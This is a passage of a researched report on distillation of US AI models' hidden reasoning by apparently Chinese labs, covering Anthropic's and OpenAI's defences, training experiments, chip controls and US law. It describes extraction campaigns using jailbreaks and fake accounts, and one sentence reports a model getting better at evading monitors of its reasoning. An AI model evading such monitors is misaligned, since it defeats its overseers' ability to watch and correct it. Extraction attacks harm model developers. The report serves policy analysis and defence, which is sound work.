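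Reinforcement learning made a larger difference than the choice of text. It raised the student trained on summaries from 1.5 to 30.6 percent on SEC-bench Pro, while the student trained on the exact reasoning scored 13.3 percent without it. So a distiller who has only summaries but uses some reinforcement learning may outperform one who has the exact reasoning but uses none. The well-funded laboratories that Anthropic and OpenAI accuse can use both, and for them the exact reasoning still adds several points.

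The advantage disappeared when the students were limited to about 16,000 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0 percent on ExploitBench under that limit, and the one trained on exact reasoning scored 13.6 percent. The second student probably scored lower because exact reasoning had taught it to work at length, so it reached the limit too soon, while the first had learned to be more concise. A distiller who wants a cheap, fast model might therefore do better with summaries, but someone trying to break into a valuable system would probably pay for the longer reasoning.

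The teacher did only programming and defensive work, yet its reasoning improved the student's score on a test of exploiting software. OpenAI concludes that a large collection of reasoning from permitted tasks can teach skills that go beyond those tasks. If so, refusing harmful requests isn't enough to stop harmful abilities from spreading. As with Anthropic's experiment, the reported results don't include the student's scores before this training. OpenAI says it will repeat the experiment with other students and training methods.

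### How the two companies' defences compare

The two companies use much the same defences, but they differ in how they treat honest developers and in what they have published.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| After an edit to an earlier message | rejects the request by default; developers can choose to drop the affected reasoning | drops the later reasoning |
| Classifiers | two stages | separate checks on input and output, including tool arguments |
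| False-positive rate | below 0.1% | not given in the November post |
| Accounts banned | tens of thousands in total | thousands to tens of thousands a week |
| Main result | 90 to 99% less reasoning extracted in real use | success rates of 0.2% and 0.9% in internal tests |

A company's legal research assistant might shorten a 50-page judgment to two relevant pages once the model has read it. On a Claude model that enforces the prefix check, the next request fails, and the developer will probably find the problem in the first test. On GPT-6.2, the assistant keeps working, but the model has to reason again without access to its earlier reasoning. The developer may notice only that the program is slower and more expensive, or that its answers are sometimes worse. Both approaches prevent a distiller from using the old reasoning after an edit. OpenAI's is less disruptive when a customer changes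 models, but Anthropic's makes the cause of the problem easier to find.

OpenAI advises developers to add new messages at the end of a conversation instead of rewriting old ones. Programs that need to shorten a conversation can use OpenAI's compaction feature, which keeps the later reasoning. Anthropic offers similar solutions.

The hidden reasoning may be getting less useful as a warning sign even to OpenAI, which can still read it. According to the system card Mowshowitz discusses, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

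The headline percentages can't be used to rank the two companies because they measure different things. Anthropic estimated how much reasoning distillers took from its platform, while OpenAI measured how often test attacks succeeded. Suppose 54 percent of 10,000 attempts against a model succeeded, giving distillers 5,400 successes. If the success rate then fell to 0.2 percent but distillers made a million attempts, they would still succeed 2,000 times. The success rate would have fallen by more than 99 percent, but the number of successes by only 63 percent.

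The size of a reduction also depends on how often attacks succeeded before. A company that cut attackers' success rate from 54 to 0.9 percent would report a reduction of about 98 percent. A company that cut it from 4 to 0.4 percent would report only 90 percent, even though attacks on its model would succeed less than half as often as attacks on the first company's. Anthropic hasn't published a success rate for attacks on Claude, so its 90 to 99 percent reduction can't be converted into one.

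OpenAI knows which requests in its test are attacks, while Anthropic has to identify them among ordinary traffic. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction*, therefore describes a fall in "suspected" extraction. However, Anthropic's figure comes from real distillers and includes the effect of bans. OpenAI's figure covers only the techniques its six attackers thought of, and they may have missed some that a determined laboratory would find. Running the same attackers against both companies' models, with the same budget and definition of success, would give a fair comparison.

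Google has the same problem, but there is much less information about its defences. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* cites an NBC News report that one campaign sent more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini. That figure doesn't show how much of the attack Google stopped.

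## What less harvesting means for Chinese developers and US policy

If distillers now get much less of Claude's reasoning, the effect on Chinese AI depends on how much Chinese developers needed it. Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It supported this with counts of exchanges, which don't measure how much the exchanges improved any model. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, a US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

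### What copying can and can't replace

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who helped build the Olmo open models, responded to Anthropic's February post in his newsletter, Interconnects. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model, but thought the totals for Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve their models. But he wouldn't call distillation crucial to Chinese models' gains in later training, and he doubted that anyone could easily express the benefit as months gained on the United States.

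Training on copied text doesn't always help a student model. Researchers have often seen a student get worse after training on a particular teacher's output, which is why Lambert calls using it well "fundamentally a research problem". If a laboratory collects a million coding sessions in which Claude searches each project with a tool the student doesn't have, the student may learn to call the missing tool and then fail at tasks it used to manage. The laboratory has to notice this, rewrite the sessions and train again, and one that does this well already has considerable skill of its own.

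In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert says most of the benefit of distillation comes near the start of a model's specialised training, when it imitates written examples. Laboratories have typically used about a million prompts for this stage. Reinforcement learning follows, and the student model has to write its own attempts, so Claude's text can't replace the computing power this stage needs. Copying helps most when a laboratory enters a subject where it is far behind, such as the physics problems in the CritPt benchmark. Lambert adds that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and concludes that distillation is becoming less important.

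Beren (2026) agrees in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that the big gains come from reinforcement learning. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' output, and suspects that Chinese labs do so because hiring experts to write examples is slower and far more expensive. If so, losing Claude would raise their costs more than it would limit what they can build.

Lambert and Beren may understate the benefit. In OpenAI's experiment, the student trained on exact reasoning kept a lead of roughly 8 to 10 points after a light round of reinforcement learning. Lambert also discounted the use of Claude as a grader partly because it involved so few exchanges, but Anthropic's September report counted 12.1 million from DeepSeek in two weeks. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, also relied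 on the old count when he pointed out that DeepSeek had distilled the least of the three companies accused in February, yet made some of China's most powerful models. His argument still holds for DeepSeek's earlier models, but not for the one it released in September, two months after the larger campaign.

According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a company reach similar abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less.

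The evidence for this is thin. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen models, the apparent saving depended heavily on the test, from several-fold on hard science questions to at least a hundredfold on mathematics. Small students also lose much of the original model's accuracy. R1 solved 79.8 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, while its 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6 percent and its 1.5-billion-parameter student solved 28.9 percent.

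How much a laboratory needs Claude also depends on the data it already has. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent developers distil because they lack good data, while laboratories inside large technology groups can use data from the group's other businesses. It noted that Anthropic hadn't caught any of the large groups distilling. Anthropic has since attributed the largest campaign it has identified to Alibaba, so laboratories with plenty of data evidently still have reason to distil.

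Chinese researchers have openly described training on American models' output. The Reuters investigation drew on more than 300 Chinese documents, including a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The university's researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* finds that the Chinese literature shows a deliberate effort to copy leading models' reasoning and includes some work on avoiding detection. These papers establish that Chinese researchers want the reasoning and know how to use it, but they don't show how much of a commercial model's ability came from it.

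### Estimates of the lead

Benchmark scores can't settle the question either. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. 金融界's *彭博：DeepSeek新模型发力，中美顶尖AI跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg Intelligence report that measures the gap in scores instead. The report put the best Chinese model 15 percent behind early in 2026, 9 percent in May and 3 percent after DeepSeek's September release.

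The think tank SCSP acknowledges in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that data on the gap between US and Chinese models can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation. Its chart gives some reason to doubt that distillation explains all of the narrowing. On Epoch AI's index of model abilities, the gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. The three US agencies say the extraction campaigns have been going on since at least late 2024. Much of the narrowing may therefore have come before the campaigns, and the gap widened while they were under way. However, Chinese developers could have distilled American models earlier without anyone noticing.

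DeepSeek's researchers have made the most direct estimate. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that in October they put their lag behind the leading American models at three to six months, and thought it could grow to nine if they lost all access to distillation. This implies that losing distillation could set them back a further three to six months. They are better placed to know than any outsider, but the estimate is second-hand and the method behind it isn't given. It also assumes a complete cutoff, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has achieved.

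The source of Chinese developers' progress matters to policymakers, as well as the nine-month gap. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down for safety. They separate abilities that Chinese developers build at home from those that come from the United States, and consider distillation a "plausibly significant" source of the second kind. If the gap were six months and American companies stopped improving their models for a year, a rival that made all its own progress would catch up after six months and then pull ahead. A rival that depended heavily on copying would slow down as it got closer, because it would have less left to copy.

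### Delayed releases

A delay at Zhipu is the first reported sign that the safeguards have slowed a Chinese model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. It hadn't done so by November 26. One person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

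That account comes from a single anonymous source, and a company that has fallen behind schedule may prefer to blame someone else. Large training runs are also late for many ordinary reasons. The account is still plausible because Zhipu had relied on Claude to generate and clean training data, and rebuilding that system with another model could easily take weeks.

In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on November 23. It built the model on an existing one with 750 billion parameters and said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If that is accurate, the delay to GLM-5.5 sets Zhipu back less than the missed date suggests.

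The same story contains a more dramatic prediction, but it concerns chips. Moonshot expects that the time between its major releases could double, from six months to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas computing power.

### How chip controls and distillation interact

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to limit the computing power Chinese developers have for training models. Distillation weakens that policy because the teacher model has already done the heavy computation on American chips. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports tougher measures against China, calls this a loophole. According to Lambert, a company that has money but too few chips can pay for an American model's output, which is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors.

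According to 金融界's summary, China's progress has led some to question whether export restrictions work. Anthropic considers that a misreading because, in its view, the progress depended partly on copying and so doesn't show that Chinese developers can innovate around the controls. Anthropic also argued in February that large-scale extraction "requires access to advanced chips". Taken literally, this is unconvincing, because Claude's replies are generated on Anthropic's side and a laboratory needs few chips to send requests and store the results. It needs many more to train a large model on them, and still more for reinforcement learning.

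If chips and copied text both contribute to a model, restricting one makes the other more valuable. As a rough illustration, we can divide the gap in computing power by the saving from distillation:

effective gap = gap in computing power ÷ saving from distillation

Suppose an American company has ten times as much computing power as a Chinese rival, and distillation cuts the rival's computing needs by a factor of four. The American company's effective advantage then falls from 10 times to 2.5 times. The table shows what happens to that advantage if safeguards halve the saving from distillation, if chip controls halve the rival's computing power, or both.

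| | Distillation saves a factor of 4 | Distillation saves a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold gap in computing power | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Twentyfold gap | 5 times | 10 times |

In this example, either measure alone doubles the effective gap, and the two together quadruple it. The real saving varies by subject and shrinks as reinforcement learning makes up more of the training.

The two restrictions tightened within weeks of each other. On November 19, a Commerce Department rule began requiring licences for Chinese companies' access to large clusters of advanced US chips in overseas data centres. Such access had let them use Nvidia processors without importing them. The News International puts the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent. It also reports that Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal for access to newer Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The Information's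 *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* attributes Chinese developers' difficulties to the combination of this rule and the American laboratories' clampdown.

The safeguards and the chip rule overlap, which will make it hard to tell what the safeguards achieve. GLM-5.5 was probably delayed before the chip rule could have had much effect, since the rule was a week old when the delay became known. But the same person who blamed the safeguards said the new restrictions could push the release into 2027, and nobody will be able to say exactly how much of the extra delay each caused.

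Lambert expected limits on chips to matter far more than efforts to stop distillation, because he thought it almost impossible to stop distillation through thousands of scattered accounts. The October figures suggest he was too pessimistic about protecting hidden reasoning. His point holds better for ordinary answers, which Anthropic still has to send to anyone it believes is a customer.

### Whether distilled models lose their safeguards

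Anthropic's safety argument also depends on what distillation adds. In February it wrote that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the original's protections. The White House made a stronger accusation in April, in a memorandum known as NSTM-4 signed by Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to ASIS International, Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign developers "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. Showing that a developer removed a student model's refusals on purpose takes different evidence from showing that the model never learned to refuse.

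The best evidence of weak protections is Anthropic's own testing of GLM-5.3. Those tests can't show whether the weakness came from distillation or from Zhipu's choices about safety training and release.

A controlled experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could train three students from one pretrained model, the first on Claude's answers with the refusals removed, the second on the same answers with the refusals left in, and the third with reinforcement learning and no text from Claude. Suppose the first student helped with 80 percent of dangerous requests, the second with 30 percent and the third with 78 percent. The difference between the first two would come from removing the refusals, which the developer could have kept. Even without the refusals, training on Claude's answers would have made the student only slightly more willing to help than reinforcement learning did. The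 researchers would also have to compare the students' capabilities, because a model that willingly gives useless instructions isn't very dangerous.

Sokhansanj wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study these questions and to check whether existing open-weight models provide the same help. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much danger a distilled model adds.

The evidence is better for the other half of the argument, that distillation spreads dangerous abilities. OpenAI's student models became better at exploiting software after training on reasoning from programming and defensive tasks. But the White House memorandum says that models from covert distillation do not "replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity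 skills of GLM-5.1, an earlier Zhipu model. If Lebovic is right, distillation poses more of a risk than the memorandum suggests. Even if the memorandum is right, the argument can still hold, because a copy can be dangerous without matching the original.

The evidence for Anthropic's warning about military and intelligence use is also incomplete. SCSP finds documented state use and research involving DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. It cautions that its diagram of the route from Claude to state systems doesn't show an actual chain for every model. A Chinese agency that uses DeepSeek might gain nothing from Claude if DeepSeek developed the abilities the agency needs on its own.

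### Lobbying and common practice

Anthropic's disclosures have also supported its lobbying. In its February post, Anthropic used the three campaigns to argue for export controls. In May, as Sokhansanj notes, it published a policy paper highlighting distillation while President Trump was visiting China, and in June it took its accusation against Alibaba to the Senate banking committee's leaders. Defense One (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly wrote to members of the House committee on China in February about DeepSeek's "new, obfuscated methods" of distillation.

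A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai describes how a technical dispute turned into coordinated action by the US government and industry, and interprets that action as a new round of technology controls. Anthropic clearly chose some of its dates with policy in mind. The timing does not affect whether the fake accounts existed, but it is a good reason to be more sceptical of claims that go beyond the counts, such as "in significant part".

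Critics also point out that American companies distil other developers' models. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* quotes Elon Musk's testimony in his case against OpenAI. When asked whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk said that AI companies generally distil one another, then conceded that the answer was "partly" yes. Lambert adds that Nvidia's recent Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and that his team's Olmo models learned from both open and closed models. Providers' terms generally forbid using their output to build competing models, but before the Chinese cases he knew of only one prominent instance of a provider restricting a company's accounts.

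Sokhansanj extends the objection to the training of the leading models, which drew on human writing, published research and open-source software. He argues that it would be unfair to let developers learn from everyone else and then stop others from learning from their models.

These are strong objections to calling all distillation theft, but they don't justify using stolen payment cards or a network of 20,000 fake customers. Lambert accepts this, and would call such conduct jailbreaking or abuse to distinguish it from an ordinary research method. His wording has the advantage of also applying to an American company that behaved the same way.

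### The Chinese position

In July, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting where theft had occurred, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official who described the exchange to Reuters. In public, China's Commerce Ministry has rejected the American accusations as groundless and promised countermeasures.

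The Chinese government also promotes distillation. In January, eight of its agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that supports training, fine-tuning and distillation. Reuters found no document in which the government tells companies to distil American models. A factory that wants a small, cheap model to inspect car parts could distil one from a Chinese model, so the plan is weak evidence that the government supports the campaigns.

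Chinese executives say more about chips than about Claude. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports the DeepSeek founder's view that China is six to 18 months behind, mainly because it lacks computing power. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu as saying that the gap may be widening. Neither remark addresses Anthropic's accusations, but together they suggest that Chinese developers consider chips their greater problem. However, both men would benefit if the United States relaxed its chip controls.

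### What US law covers

Breach of contract is the simplest claim. In a passage Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic says that using Claude to develop competing models already violates its terms of service. Winning damages would be harder, because the person who accepted the terms may have used a false name and may live in a country where an American judgment has little effect. A company that buys transcripts from a reseller may never have accepted the terms.

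Sokhansanj considers several other legal claims and finds most of them weak. Copyright protects AI-generated text only if a person contributed enough of the authorship, and a distiller doesn't copy the model's code. Distillation doesn't in itself copy a patented method either. A trade secret must be information its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and Claude gives its ordinary answers to anyone with an account.

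A distiller who uses thousands of accounts learns more than a normal customer, and one case offers some support for a trade-secret claim on that basis. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, the defendants collected life insurance quotes in bulk, though anyone could look up the quotes one at a time. A federal appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim because they had allegedly taken enough of a private database to compete with its owner. Sokhansanj thinks distillation is too different from that case, since it involves no such database and no copied code.

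He wrote in July that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but saw "no evidence that's happening". OpenAI's September disclosure provides some evidence, since the distillers were seeking reasoning that OpenAI had encrypted. That reasoning has commercial value because nobody else has it, and both companies' training experiments help show this. Anthropic went further in its September report, stating that Moonshot and Zhipu used extracted reasoning in training.

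This strengthens the trade-secret claim but doesn't prove it. OpenAI hasn't shown how much reasoning the distillers obtained or that Moonshot was responsible. A defendant could also argue that OpenAI didn't protect the secret well enough, or that a model's reasoning about a customer's own bug reveals little about how the model works. The claim would be stronger for a collection of several million pieces of reasoning, which could reveal much about how the model solves problems. It would fail for Claude Sonnet 3.7, because Anthropic showed that model's reasoning to every customer who asked for it.

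The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, may be more useful. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the law as covering users who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, so a forbidden purpose generally isn't enough to break it. Someone who opens an account and trains a model on Claude's answers has therefore probably not committed this offence, though someone who returns under a false name after a ban may have. Sokhansanj cites a case in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used other people's credentials to get protected records from a public website. By that logic, distillers who use stolen API keys are the easiest to prosecute.

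### US government action in 2026

The government has so far done more to describe distillation than to punish it. The table lists its main steps.

| Date | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 15 | Two House Republicans introduce a bill on AI model theft | went to the Foreign Affairs Committee |
| April 22 | The committee advances the bill | not law without further votes and a signature |
| April 23 | The White House issues NSTM-4 | sets out policy for federal agencies and names no companies |
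| July | Commerce Department officials raise the issue in Chengdu | no concrete commitments from China |
| September | The NSA, CISA and the FBI issue a joint warning | names six Chinese companies |
| November 19 | The rule on overseas chips takes effect | in force |

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) aims to stop foreign adversaries from "extracting key technical features" of closed-source American models. According to FDD Action, the bill would have the government assess such attacks, publish a list of the attackers, and authorise sanctions against them. Its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, also proposed adding the text to a larger bill through the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In July, Sokhansanj still described the sanctions as a proposal, and Reuters noted in its November investigation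 that distillation itself isn't illegal.

NSTM-4 went to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). The memorandum accuses foreign entities, "principally based in China", of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract American models' abilities. AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that the administration promised to work with American companies to identify such campaigns. The memorandum also defends legitimate distillation, which Kratsios calls a "vital part" of creating open models.

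The policy institute IAPS wanted the White House to state which legal powers it would use, and its *AI Distillation Attacks* suggests two. One is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. The other is a 2022 law protecting American intellectual property, which provides for sanctions over trade secret theft. Sanctions under that law depend on the same disputed claim about trade secrets, so the evidence on hidden reasoning could matter to a sanctions case even if no company goes to court. Just Security proposes combining the Entity List with a new executive order on sanctions, and increasing the pressure in stages.

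Sanctions would probably hurt a company that needs American chips or wants American customers, but they would do less to a reseller with no public name. Sokhansanj therefore prefers a policy of helping AI companies share information about fraudulent accounts, with guidance that this won't break competition law. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, calls the House bill a strong starting point but wants changes so that it isn't broad enough to discourage legitimate research.

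Lambert worries about American users of Chinese open models. A university group might build a medical research tool on Qwen, then find that a new rule makes it legally risky to use any model whose developer distilled Claude. He estimates that it would take at least six months for researchers to adopt American replacements, and that many would have moved to closed systems by then.

Lambert also passes on an argument from Kevin Xu, who writes Interconnected, that blocking distillation could backfire. Chinese laboratories that rely on copying may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, so cutting them off might give the United States a short-term advantage and a stronger competitor later. This would be more persuasive if the laboratories had been doing little research of their own, but Lambert credits them with excellent reinforcement learning systems, so they have evidently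 been learning those techniques while they copied.
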